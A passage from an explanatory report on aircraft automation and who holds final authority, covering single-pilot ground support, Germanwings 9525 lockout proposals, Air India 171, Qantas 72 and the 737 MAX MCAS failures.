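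#### Descending automatically

The European study assumes that an aircraft approved for eMCO would start an emergency descent by itself after losing cabin pressure, as one with Autoland does. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because a crew still able to fly would want the descent too.

However, an automatic descent would be a bad general response to a pilot's silence. It would not have helped a man having a seizure in a pressurised cockpit, and it would have taken the aircraft down through other traffic with nobody talking to controllers. In most medical emergencies in the cruise, it is safest for the autopilot to keep flying as before for the first few minutes.

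#### Help from the ground

A single-pilot airliner has no one to wake. Xu and colleagues describe a NASA scheme that divides flights according to whether the pilot is fit and whether anything else is wrong:

| | Normal flight | Abnormal flight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot fit** | One person on the ground supports several aircraft | One person on the ground acts as co-pilot for this aircraft |
| **Pilot incapacitated** | A ground operator becomes captain and lands the aircraft through its onboard systems | The same, with help from several colleagues |

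The ground operator can talk to the pilot before taking over, and a slurred or nonsensical answer would reveal a problem that a button prompt might miss. Simulator studies in the review found that help from the ground reduced the pilot's workload in abnormal situations, and that separating crew members did not significantly worsen how well they flew, although pilots disliked it.

These experiments mostly tested support for a pilot who was awake. Xu and colleagues say that research on incapacitation in single-pilot aircraft had barely begun, and that one model in which better automation prevented accidents had not been tested experimentally. They also list basic unsettled questions, such as how the ground operator would know that he must take over, and whether authority should pass to him or to the aircraft. More recent work includes RESPONSE, an EU-funded project on automated support for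 single-pilot flights after an incapacitation. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, such flights would also change the work of controllers and other ground staff.

#### A machine copilot

Another proposal is a machine copilot that monitors the flight, checks the pilot's actions and suggests what to do, but leaves the final decision to the pilot. It could replace some of the cross-checking lost when a pilot flies alone. In the A350 experiment, one lone pilot facing a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after his colleague returned. A warning such as "that runway is too short" might have prompted him to correct it sooner. If a suggestion were wrong, the pilot would lose only the time it took to reject it.

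Xu and colleagues describe several early designs. One, called the Virtual Pilot Assistant, would monitor the pilot's heart, eyes and brain, and share tasks with the pilot. Another lets the pilot delegate work by choosing from prepared plays, as in team sports. Pilots in a preliminary experiment thought this design helped them work with the machine, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it makes flights safer.

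The review recommends that humans always keep final authority. That works well while the pilot is awake, but the machine would need instructions in advance for when the pilot is unconscious. For example, it might announce a diversion and carry it out if the pilot did not object within two minutes. The pilot would then keep final authority for as long as he could exercise it.

Once a pilot is found to be incapacitated, a ground operator could hold final authority in his place, but only while the data link works. NASA's scheme makes an exception for aircraft that have lost contact. No person could then command the aircraft, so a single-pilot airliner would need to be able to choose an airport and land by itself, however good the support from the ground.

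## Pilots who mean harm: Germanwings 9525 and proposals to lock pilots out

A pilot who intends to crash can correctly answer every prompt that checks whether he is conscious. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, he left the autopilot on throughout the descent.

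The aircraft had levelled off at 38,000 feet on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. About half a minute later, the co-pilot changed the selected altitude to 100 feet, the lowest value the A320 accepts, and the aircraft began to descend on autopilot. Over the next few minutes he raised the selected speed to 350 knots, the highest he could choose. He did not answer the controllers, the cabin telephone or the people striking the door. A warning to pull up sounded for the last 25 seconds before the aircraft hit the mountains, ten minutes after he had selected 100 feet.

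All the co-pilot's commands were valid. The A320 limited the speed he could select, but nothing on board stopped the autopilot from following an altitude setting far below the terrain ahead.

The cockpit door lock gave a conscious pilot inside authority over anyone outside, because its designers had assumed that any danger would come from outside the cockpit. To reach an unconscious pilot, a crew member could enter an emergency code, and if nobody in the cockpit reacted within 15 seconds, the door would unlock for five seconds. But a conscious pilot could override the request with a switch, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes and could be used again.

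### What changed after the crash

BEA made eleven safety recommendations, which dealt mainly with pilots' mental health. None concerned the flight controls or the door. The co-pilot probably had psychotic depression, which he had hidden from his employer, and none of the doctors who treated him had told the authorities. The investigators wanted closer follow-up of pilots with a psychiatric history, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and more financial protection for pilots who lose their licence.

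These measures could keep some dangerous pilots on the ground, but specialists told BEA that sudden psychosis is impossible to predict and that a patient can hide symptoms from an examiner. A second pilot also offers less protection against a malicious colleague than against an unconscious one. BEA therefore suggested that the acceptable risk of missing a dangerous mental disorder should be at least 100 times lower than the 1 per cent normally accepted for physical incapacitation, but admitted that this might be difficult to achieve.

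The investigators also considered letting crew members open the door from outside with their fingerprints, and moving the door so that the lavatory was inside the secure area. They made no recommendation because they thought attacks by outsiders were a greater threat, and because the alternatives either weakened security or added cost.

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. A flight attendant in the cockpit could open the door, and BEA thought another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in people about to commit suicide. But BEA noted that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and that the rule gave one more person access to the cockpit. A German task force concluded that the rule improved safety, although the pilots' and flight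 attendants' unions suggested it could be abolished.

EASA then surveyed airlines and others about their experience and reported the results in its *Summary of survey results* (2016). In July 2016 it relaxed its advice. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines could decide whether to keep the two-person procedure once they had assessed the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, was among the airlines that dropped it.

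EASA (2026) revised its bulletin again in May, citing research showing that reinforced doors can create risks when a pilot is incapacitated and that keeping two people in the cockpit can reduce those risks. The two-person rule, introduced because of a malicious pilot, may therefore be more useful when a pilot is ill, as on the A321 over Spain.

### Refusing to fly into the ground

The simplest technical proposal is a hard limit on the autopilot, which would reject any altitude setting that led into terrain. The computer would check only the setting, not the pilot's intentions. A pilot could still override the limit by disconnecting the autopilot. The limit would need exceptions for approaches to mountain airports, but it would otherwise barely restrict well-meaning pilots, who have no good reason to set the autopilot to fly into terrain.

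This limit would have blocked the method the Germanwings co-pilot used, but he could still have disconnected the autopilot and dived by hand. BEA found twelve events from 1980 onwards in which a crew member had endangered an aircraft deliberately, might have done so, or was mentally disturbed. Four of them show how much a limit would have to cover:

| Flight | Recorded actions | The other pilot |
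|---|---|---|
| LAM, Namibia, 2013 | Someone selected altitudes that sent the aircraft towards the ground on autopilot | Outside the cockpit; the captain was alone inside |
| EgyptAir, North Atlantic, 1999 | The relief co-pilot commanded the nose down after the autopilot disengaged, and the engines were shut down; his reasons remain undetermined | The captain returned and tried to pull up |
| Royal Air Maroc, Morocco, 1994 | The captain disconnected the autopilot and dived | In the cockpit, but unable to stop him |
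| Japan Airlines, Japan, 1982 | The captain pushed the nose down at 164 feet on final approach | In the cockpit, pulling the other way |

An autopilot limit would have applied only to the LAM flight. Stopping the other three would have required a computer that could overrule a pilot flying by hand. An airliner version of Auto-GCAS might have pulled the EgyptAir aircraft out of its dive, but it could not have restored engine power. The Japan Airlines aircraft was about to land, so flying towards the ground was normal until the last few seconds.

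A limit that the pilot could not override would also need exceptions for emergencies. A crew that has lost all engine power may have to land in a field or on a river. If a computer kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft would lose speed and could stall.

Even if the aircraft refused to fly into terrain, the malicious pilot would still be in the cockpit and everyone else would be locked out. The aircraft might keep refusing until it ran out of fuel, and a ground-avoidance system cannot save even a fighter without fuel. One solution might be to disable the cockpit's lock switch after the pilot had repeatedly tried to fly into terrain, so that the captain could enter with the emergency code. An intruder could not easily disable the switch this way from the cabin, although a crew manoeuvring violently to resist a hijacking might do so by accident.

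Unlike Auto-GCAS, the corresponding safety system on the Germanwings A320 could only warn.

### An autopilot the pilot cannot disconnect

Boeing's 2006 patent goes further and describes an autopilot that people on board cannot disconnect once it is engaged. During a hijacking, a pilot could switch it on before losing control of the cockpit. If the pilot is the attacker, it has to be switched on by a crew member in the cabin, an operator on the ground, the computer itself, or some other means. No airliner is known to have carried this kind of autopilot in service.

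An automatic landing system that pilots could not override might have saved everyone on board Germanwings 9525 if the captain could have engaged it from outside the cockpit. But having no override would make mistaken activations much more dangerous. The Cirrus pilot near Austin would have had to let Autoland land the jet, even with something on the runway, and the King Air crew in Colorado could not have stepped in if the system had malfunctioned.

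Locking the pilot out of steering would not be enough to prevent a deliberate crash. The pilot could still lower the landing gear at high speed, set the flaps unevenly or pull critical circuit breakers, according to Driscoll's *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, a set of slides on Honeywell research for NASA. To prevent all of these, the computer would need authority over the fuel, electrical power, brakes and many other systems.

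A circuit breaker shows why this is difficult. It must open to stop a short circuit from starting a fire, but stay closed to power essential equipment. The computer therefore cannot make every breaker safe by leaving it in one position, and a faulty computer could cause the failure it is meant to prevent.

Driscoll also notes that tolerating a single fault in which one part of the system sends different data to different computers requires at least four separate units and three independent communication paths. He judged that a system able to take over from a fully incapacitated crew would be too invasive and expensive to retrofit, and still very expensive to build into new aircraft. A system that also had to resist a malicious crew would be at least as hard to build.

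His reliability target is one failure in a billion, the same as for the flight controls. To use invented figures, if airlines flew 50 million hours a year and lost one aircraft to a malicious pilot every five years, there would be four such crashes per billion flight hours. A lockout system that prevented all four but caused one crash per billion hours would save more aircraft than it destroyed. If it failed ten times as often, it would cause ten crashes for every four it prevented.

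### Taking control from the ground

A ground operator could take over when something looked wrong, then either return control to the pilot or land the aircraft remotely. The person making the decision would not be in the aircraft with the attacker, but would need good information quickly.

The first unanswered call to the Germanwings flight came almost three minutes after the descent began and a little over seven minutes before impact. The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude of 100 feet, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. Displaying it would have been useful even without remote control, because controllers could have seen at once that the descent was not ordinary, though they could not have stopped it. The fighter sent by the French Air Force took off seven minutes after the crash.

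Remote control might have saved the flight, but it would also have created new ways to attack other flights. Driscoll points out that a malicious ground operator would not die in the crash and could destroy several aircraft. He proposes requiring two independent ground crews to agree, each with its own communication link. This makes one rogue operator less dangerous, but it is expensive, and losing either link would prevent a rescue.

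An outsider might also impersonate the operator. Driscoll reports 18 cases of people pretending to be air traffic controllers in the United Kingdom in 1999. A pilot can question or ignore a suspicious radio instruction, but a ground link with final authority would remove that protection.

Encryption can help the aircraft recognise genuine commands, but somebody has to create, distribute and replace the secret keys. An airline may not want a foreign government to have keys that could control its aircraft, and some countries restrict or ban imported encryption. Encrypting and checking messages also takes time, and the delay matters if somebody on the ground is steering the aircraft through a live link.

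Even with good encryption, someone must decide whether the ground or the cockpit prevails when they disagree. Giving the ground final authority lets a forged or malicious command override an honest pilot, while giving it to the pilot lets a malicious one block a rescue from the ground. Driscoll argues that the same party must have final authority in every situation, because otherwise someone would first need the authority to decide which situation applies.

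His argument is strong when there are only two parties, but a third could help. On the Germanwings flight, a rule could have required both the captain in the cabin and an operator on the ground to approve a takeover. A forged ground command would have failed without the captain's approval, and the captain could not have seized control alone. The rule would still be vulnerable to hijackers who coerced the captain, and it would fail if the only pilot were malicious. Xu and colleagues raise an even harder case, in which the pilot and the ground operator are both hostile, and ask whether a backup operator would be necessary.

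Ground takeover remains a research proposal for airliners. Driscoll suggests that systems with this much authority might be acceptable sooner on cargo flights or restricted routes. This would put fewer passengers at risk, but a cargo aircraft under hostile control could still kill people on the ground.

### Whether a machine can infer intent

SAFEE, a European aircraft security project, took a different approach to pilot incapacitation and suicide. According to Xu and colleagues, its researchers aimed to develop one system to monitor the pilot's health and another to monitor the aircraft. Abnormal readings could trigger an alarm or a takeover, but designers would still have to decide who could cancel it. Neither system appears to have become standard equipment on airliners.

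A health monitor might not have helped on the Germanwings flight. The co-pilot was still breathing seconds before impact and had been changing the speed settings during the descent. A camera or heart monitor might have detected stress, but stress is also normal in an emergency.

At first, the descent alone did not prove that the co-pilot meant harm. A crew that has lost cabin pressure would also reduce power and descend quickly, and might not answer the radio while putting on oxygen masks. If the co-pilot had first selected 10,000 feet, the autopilot would have taken eight minutes to get there at 3,500 feet per minute, and for much of that time the flight could have looked like a genuine emergency. However, a computer with a terrain map might have detected that 10,000 feet was too low over the Alps.

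Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 genuine emergency descents for every malicious one, and that one honest crew in 20 stays silent for the first two minutes. Then for every malicious pilot who stays silent, 50 honest crews would too. A fast descent and an unanswered call would mean only about a 2 per cent chance of malice, far too low to justify locking the pilots out.

An altitude setting below the terrain is much stronger evidence. If only one in 1,000 of those honest crews entered such a setting by mistake, adding it to the silence and the fast descent would raise the probability to about 95 per cent. But this would work only until malicious pilots learned what the monitor checked. They could then choose a normal altitude, answer the radio, and dive by hand when it was too late to stop them.

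On the previous flight that morning, while the co-pilot was alone in the cockpit, he briefly selected a target altitude of 100 feet, then selected it again for most of a nearly two-minute period. Nobody noticed, because controllers had cleared the aircraft to descend and its path looked normal. The BEA said these actions could be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide.

A monitor could have reported the co-pilot's settings to the airline more than an hour and a half before the aircraft left Barcelona. Two strange settings would not have proved that he intended to crash, but would have justified asking him about them before he flew again. Questioning him would be a better response to uncertain evidence than an automatic takeover, because a false alarm would usually lead only to an awkward conversation and perhaps a delay.

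#### Air India 171

The Air India crash of 12 June 2025 shows how hard it can be to infer intent even from a recorded action. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026), the official preliminary report found that both fuel control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after take-off, stopping the engines' fuel supply.

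The preliminary report did not establish why the switches had moved. One pilot asked the other why the fuel had been cut off, and the other denied doing it, but investigators did not identify who said what. The exchange fits several explanations and does not establish that either pilot intended to crash.

In July 2026 the Indian government said that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism but were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The finding makes a defective lock less likely, but it doesn't show who or what moved the switches.

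The investigators had also prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and conducted a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind. On 18 November 2026, the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly complete. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that no date had been set for the final report. The pilots' federation wants investigators to examine the earlier electrical failure, although it does not claim that the failure caused the crash.

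After 17 months, the public still had no official explanation for why the switches had moved. An onboard computer would have had only seconds to decide whether a pilot had moved them deliberately, moved them by mistake, or not moved them at all.

Designers could base the rule on the danger, as with Auto-GCAS, so the computer might not need to judge the pilot's motives. The aircraft would block any command to cut fuel to both engines just after take-off. That could protect against mistaken commands as well as malicious ones. But pilots also use the fuel switches to shut down burning engines and to restart failed ones, so a computer that wrongly blocked the switches could turn a survivable emergency into a crash.

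## Machines that overruled able pilots: Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX

Airliners already carry software that can limit or counteract the commands of an able pilot. Much of it is meant to prevent stalls, and it works well as long as its sensors are accurate. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008 and on two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings made such software push the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it.

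### Hard limits and soft limits

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. One of its limits is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the airflow over the wing breaks up, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. Envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft within the envelope, for example by lowering the nose before the wing stalls.

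When everything is working, the Airbus A330's flight computers follow rules called "normal law", which set hard limits on angle of attack, load, pitch, bank and speed. After certain failures the computers switch to alternate law, which drops some of the limits, and after further failures to direct law, which has none. The computers therefore lose authority as their information gets worse, but only if they detect the fault.

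Boeing has traditionally used soft limits, which a determined pilot can overpower. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reproduces an FAA summary of the Airbus and Boeing automation philosophies. Airbus wants automation to keep the aircraft inside the normal envelope, and not to work against the pilot there unless safety absolutely requires it. Boeing makes the pilot the final authority and treats automation as an aid.

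The case for hard limits is strongest when a pilot has to react violently. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will raise the nose as far as the wing allows without stalling. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull while trying to avoid the mountain. Hard limits also protect against a startled pilot who does the wrong thing.

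Soft limits are better in emergencies that the designers did not foresee. An often-cited example is the Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco in 1985. The captain's recovery put a load of about 5 g on the aircraft, roughly twice what its designers had to allow for, which bent it but did not break it up. With a hard limit of 2.5 g, the pull-out would have been gentler and the aircraft would have lost more height. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive altogether, so the example also supports hard limits.

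Kahn and colleagues point out that Airbus and Boeing aircraft both have good safety records, and conclude that either company's philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. The records cannot show which philosophy is safer, because the two companies' aircraft also differ in age, routes and operators.

According to *Who has ultimate authority*, a post on a pilots' forum, people worried when fly-by-wire was new that a failed system would leave pilots unable to use the aircraft's full capabilities. This happened for a few seconds on Qantas 72.

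### Qantas 72: two seconds without a working stick

On 7 October 2008, an A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three units that measured airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and the aircraft's motion. At 04:40:26 UTC, one of them began mixing correct values with brief false ones, or spikes. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the unit was probably labelling some values as the wrong measurement.

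The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took over by hand. Stall and overspeed warnings went off, although the aircraft was close to neither. The captain noticed that the airspeed and altitude on his own display were fluctuating, so he flew by the other displays, which were steady. He was right to distrust his own display, but the flight computers did not reject the faulty data, and two minutes after the first spikes they pushed the nose down.

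#### How the computers accepted a false reading

The computers had three angle-of-attack readings and a procedure for ignoring a bad one. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. Normally, use the average of sensors 1 and 2.
2. If either of them differs too much from the middle value of all three, ignore the current readings and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasts for more than one second, reject that sensor's unit for the rest of the flight.
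4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the average of the current readings again.

Always using the middle value would have been simpler and would have stopped this fault. The designers avoided it because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then come from one of them instead of the correct sensor on the left.

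The weak point was the fourth step, in which the computers used the new average without first comparing the sensors. A first spike, shorter than one second, started the 1.2-second wait but did not make the computers reject the unit. A second spike was present when the wait ended, so sensor 1 read 50.6 degrees while sensor 2 read 2.3 degrees, which was normal for cruise. The average was about 26 degrees, far above the angle at which the wing would stall.

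Two functions responded. The stall protection moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that control pitch, by 4 degrees. Another function, which counteracts the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angles of attack, added 6 degrees. The same thing happened again less than three minutes later, after a more complicated series of spikes:

| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
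|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 04:42:27 | 04:45:08 |
| Steepest nose-down angle | 8.4° | About 3.5° |
| Time for which the captain's stick had no effect on pitch | About 1.8 seconds | About 2.8 seconds |
| Height lost before recovery | 690 feet | 400 feet |

The second was milder because the computers switched to alternate law partway through, which removed the stall protection's share of the movement.

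#### What the captain could do

Both times, the captain immediately pulled back on the stick. The aircraft did not respond until the false angle had stopped affecting the computers' calculations. It then responded normally, and he climbed back to 37,000 feet. He lacked full control for only about five seconds of the emergency, but the harm happened in the first two of those seconds.

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes later.

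A soft limit would probably have helped only a little. Even a quick pilot needs a large fraction of a second to react to a sudden drop, and by then people not wearing seat belts would have been leaving their seats.

The crew could have prevented the second pitch-down by pressing a button on the overhead panel that switches off the air-data half of the faulty unit. But the unit indicated a fault only in its other half, which measures the aircraft's motion, and kept marking the false air data as valid. The crew dealt with a stream of other fault messages instead. Later, on the advice of engineers on the ground, they switched off one of the flight control computers, but the warnings continued.

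#### What limited the damage

The A330's designers had restricted when the two functions could act. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would reject a unit after one second of false readings. The other function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet and found that the aircraft would lose less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing.

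The ATSB therefore classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic. Certification guidance allowed up to one hazardous failure per 10 million flight hours. This was the only such pitch-down in over 28 million hours of A330 and A340 flying, so the design met the standard, although one event is too few to give a precise rate.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit, then redesigned the software that processed the angle of attack. The manufacturer improved the unit's self-test. Airbus kept the protections, and although the ATSB did not count the stalls they had prevented, that decision seems right. The accident came from a gap in checking the data, which Airbus could close without removing the hard limits.

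### MCAS: a small function with a large effect

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with bigger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise more readily at high angles of attack. It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in that situation (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). AirlineRatings describes MCAS as an extension of an automatic trim system the 737 already had. It served a similar purpose to the A330 function that supplied 6 of the 10 degrees on Qantas 72.

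MCAS acted on the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots move the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its pitch without constant pressure on the control column. The column moves the smaller elevators behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, even a full pull on the column may not raise the nose.

The original MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. It used one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. When that sensor gave a high reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading was still high, MCAS started again about five seconds later, and it could repeat this without limit.

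A pilot could respond in four ways:

- **Pulling the column back** raised the elevators but did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing removed this effect for MCAS, because the system had to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up.
- **Pressing the thumb switches** on the control wheel stopped MCAS and reversed the trim, but only until it restarted.
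- **Extending the flaps** stopped it for as long as they stayed out.
- **Moving two cutout switches** between the seats disconnected the trim motor for good. The pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

On paper, MCAS was therefore easy to override. But Boeing did not tell pilots that it existed, and neither the flight manual nor the training for the MAX covered it. Although pilots had final authority, those who had never heard of MCAS could overrule it only by luck or by treating it as some other fault. According to Air Facts Journal, a Boeing official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had not wanted to overwhelm average pilots with technical detail. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the omission violated Boeing's own principle of designing for what pilots already know from training and experience.

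### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. A mechanic had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement. The check after installation should have caught the error. The new sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right. According to Creedy, an alert meant to tell the crew that the sensors disagreed was not working.

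Another crew had flown the aircraft to Jakarta the previous evening with the same fault. They used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the cutout switches, and arrived safely. But they did not write in the aircraft's log that they had used the checklist, or that a stall warning had sounded continuously. The investigators found that this left both the mechanics and the next crew without information they needed, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

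#### The captain holds the aircraft

KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the flaps were fully up, automatic trim pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet.

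The captain then called for the flaps to be extended again, and MCAS did nothing for more than two minutes. Extending the flaps was one of the ways to stop it, though the pilots apparently didn't realise this. The flaps were later retracted, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS began again in the same second they finished retracting.

Over about the next five minutes, it trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain responded with the thumb switches every time, on average after four or five seconds. KNKT's figures add up to about two minutes of nose-up trim by the captain to cancel about a minute and a half of nose-down trim. He kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet but never used the cutout switches.

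Meanwhile, the first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud while answering air traffic control. The checklist dealt with the false speed readings, which were a real problem but not the one pushing the nose down. Controllers gave the crew six changes of heading to avoid other traffic, according to slides published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research organisation.

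#### The first officer takes over

About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's timeline contains no explanation from the captain of how much trimming he had been doing. The stabiliser was then at 5.4 units on the trim scale, on which a lower number means more nose-down trim:

| Time (UTC) | Trim commands | Trim afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
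|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS down for 8 seconds, then first officer up for 1 | 3.5 | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS down for about 3 seconds, then first officer up for 1 | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:19 | First officer up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | First officer up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | Not given |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
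| 23:31:53 | MCAS starts again; the recording ends a second later | | |

The first officer used only 10 seconds of nose-up trim against at least 23 seconds of nose-down trim. He mostly pulled on the column instead, and the force he needed grew with each activation. US design rules limit the pull a pilot may need to 75 pounds, with both hands and only for a short time. When the force reached 93 pounds, the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The first officer called out that the aircraft was going down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller, replied that it was okay.

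Differences in skill only partly explain why the captain kept control of the aircraft and the first officer did not. KNKT found weaknesses in how the crew flew manually, used checklists and communicated, and similar problems had appeared earlier in their training records. The first officer's records include difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand. But the captain's method worked only if somebody repeated it every 15 seconds or so, and the first officer had to learn it in less than a minute while the nose was already dropping.

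KNKT listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises KNKT's conclusion: Boeing was the catalyst for the disaster, which would not have happened without the other failures. KNKT called the design of MCAS and its certification by US regulators "inadequate", according to The Phnom Penh Post.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and that pilots should respond by using the cutout switches. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

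The captain was 29 and had over 8,000 flying hours, but only 103 on the MAX, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. He took a computer-based course on the new model in July 2018, before Boeing told pilots about MCAS.

The left angle-of-attack sensor failed just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down once the flaps were up. This crew did find the cutout switches, but used them before trimming the nose all the way back up. That left the stabiliser trimmed too far nose-down with its motor disconnected. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft accelerated beyond its maximum speed. The faster it flew, the harder the air pressed on the tail, until the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand.

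The motor then came back on, almost certainly because the crew wanted to use the thumb switches. They made two very short nose-up inputs. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

#### The dispute about the crew

Ethiopia's investigators attributed the accident to MCAS acting on false data. The American NTSB and the French BEA, which both took part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew. The NTSB thought the pilots could have kept control by using the thumb switches for longer and reducing power. The BEA also criticised how the pilots worked together.

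The criticism is probably right about what would have saved the aircraft. The Lion Air captain showed that the thumb switches could hold off MCAS for several minutes, and the trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But the override was demanding, because the crew had to trim the nose up before using the cutout switches and control their speed throughout. The false stall warning made this harder, because a pilot who believes the aircraft is about to stall has good reason not to reduce power.

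Kahn and colleagues quote an NTSB review of the two crashes and the earlier Lion Air flight, which found that the three crews responded in different ways and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had used those assumptions to decide how dangerous a faulty MCAS would be. Whatever blame the pilots deserve, assumptions that were wrong about all three crews are a poor basis for a safety assessment, even if a better crew would have behaved as expected.

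### Cutting back the machine's authority

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had made three main changes to MCAS.

The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The sensors on Lion Air 610 differed by 21 degrees, so this change alone would have prevented every activation on that flight.

MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, so it no longer starts again after the pilot trims if a sensor stays stuck at a high value. After the Lion Air first officer took over, the first activation and his brief response left the trim at 3.5 units, and the later activations took it to 0.3.

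There is now a limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so the pilot can still raise the nose and keep control by pulling back on the column alone, which is the first thing almost any pilot would do.

Pilots also receive simulator training, and their manuals describe the system.

The changes overlap, which is sensible. If both sensors gave the same false reading, comparing them would not reveal the error, but MCAS would still activate only once, with limited effect. A pilot who had forgotten about MCAS could pull back on the control column and have time to work out what was wrong.

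The drawback of comparing two sensors is that the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it has to do nothing. If the aircraft then reached a high angle of attack, MCAS would not help. The designers of Auto-GCAS accepted a similar risk when they made it shut down if its data might be unreliable. The risk is even easier to justify for MCAS, because the situation it was built for is rare and an able pilot can handle it. For the same reasons, it is hard to justify giving such a function enough power to crash the aircraft.

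MCAS can still move the stabiliser without the pilots' approval. Boeing reduced how often and how far it can do so, and made each action reversible with a movement pilots already know.

### What a usable override needs

A pilot has to know that a machine exists before she can override it. A sentence in a manual can tell her, but she may not remember it in an emergency, and the computer-based course that the Ethiopian captain took would have given him no practice. Pilots need to have felt the system act at least once, preferably in a simulator with the other alarms sounding. A pilot who works out how to control the problem also has to tell her colleague before handing over.

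The pilot then has to recognise that the machine is acting. On the 737, the trim wheels beside the pilots turn visibly and noisily whenever the stabiliser moves, including when MCAS moves it. But the wheels also turn often on ordinary flights, so their movement is a weak sign that something is wrong. While the flaps were out on Lion Air 610, another automatic function trimmed the nose down several times for a second or two. A message naming the function and the sensor it was using would be much clearer, unless it arrived among twenty others, as it might have on Qantas 72.

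The pilot also needs enough time to respond. The faster the machine can do harm, the less time she has, so a designer can give her more by making the machine act more slowly or in smaller steps. The override also must not take more strength than she has. A designer should check the force needed at the highest speed the aircraft might reach in the emergency, not only at the speed when it begins.

A pilot has to pass all of these tests, so an override can be unreliable even when she is likely to pass each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that she must know about the system, recognise it, have enough time and have enough strength, and that she has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test if she has passed the ones before it. The override will work 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66 per cent.

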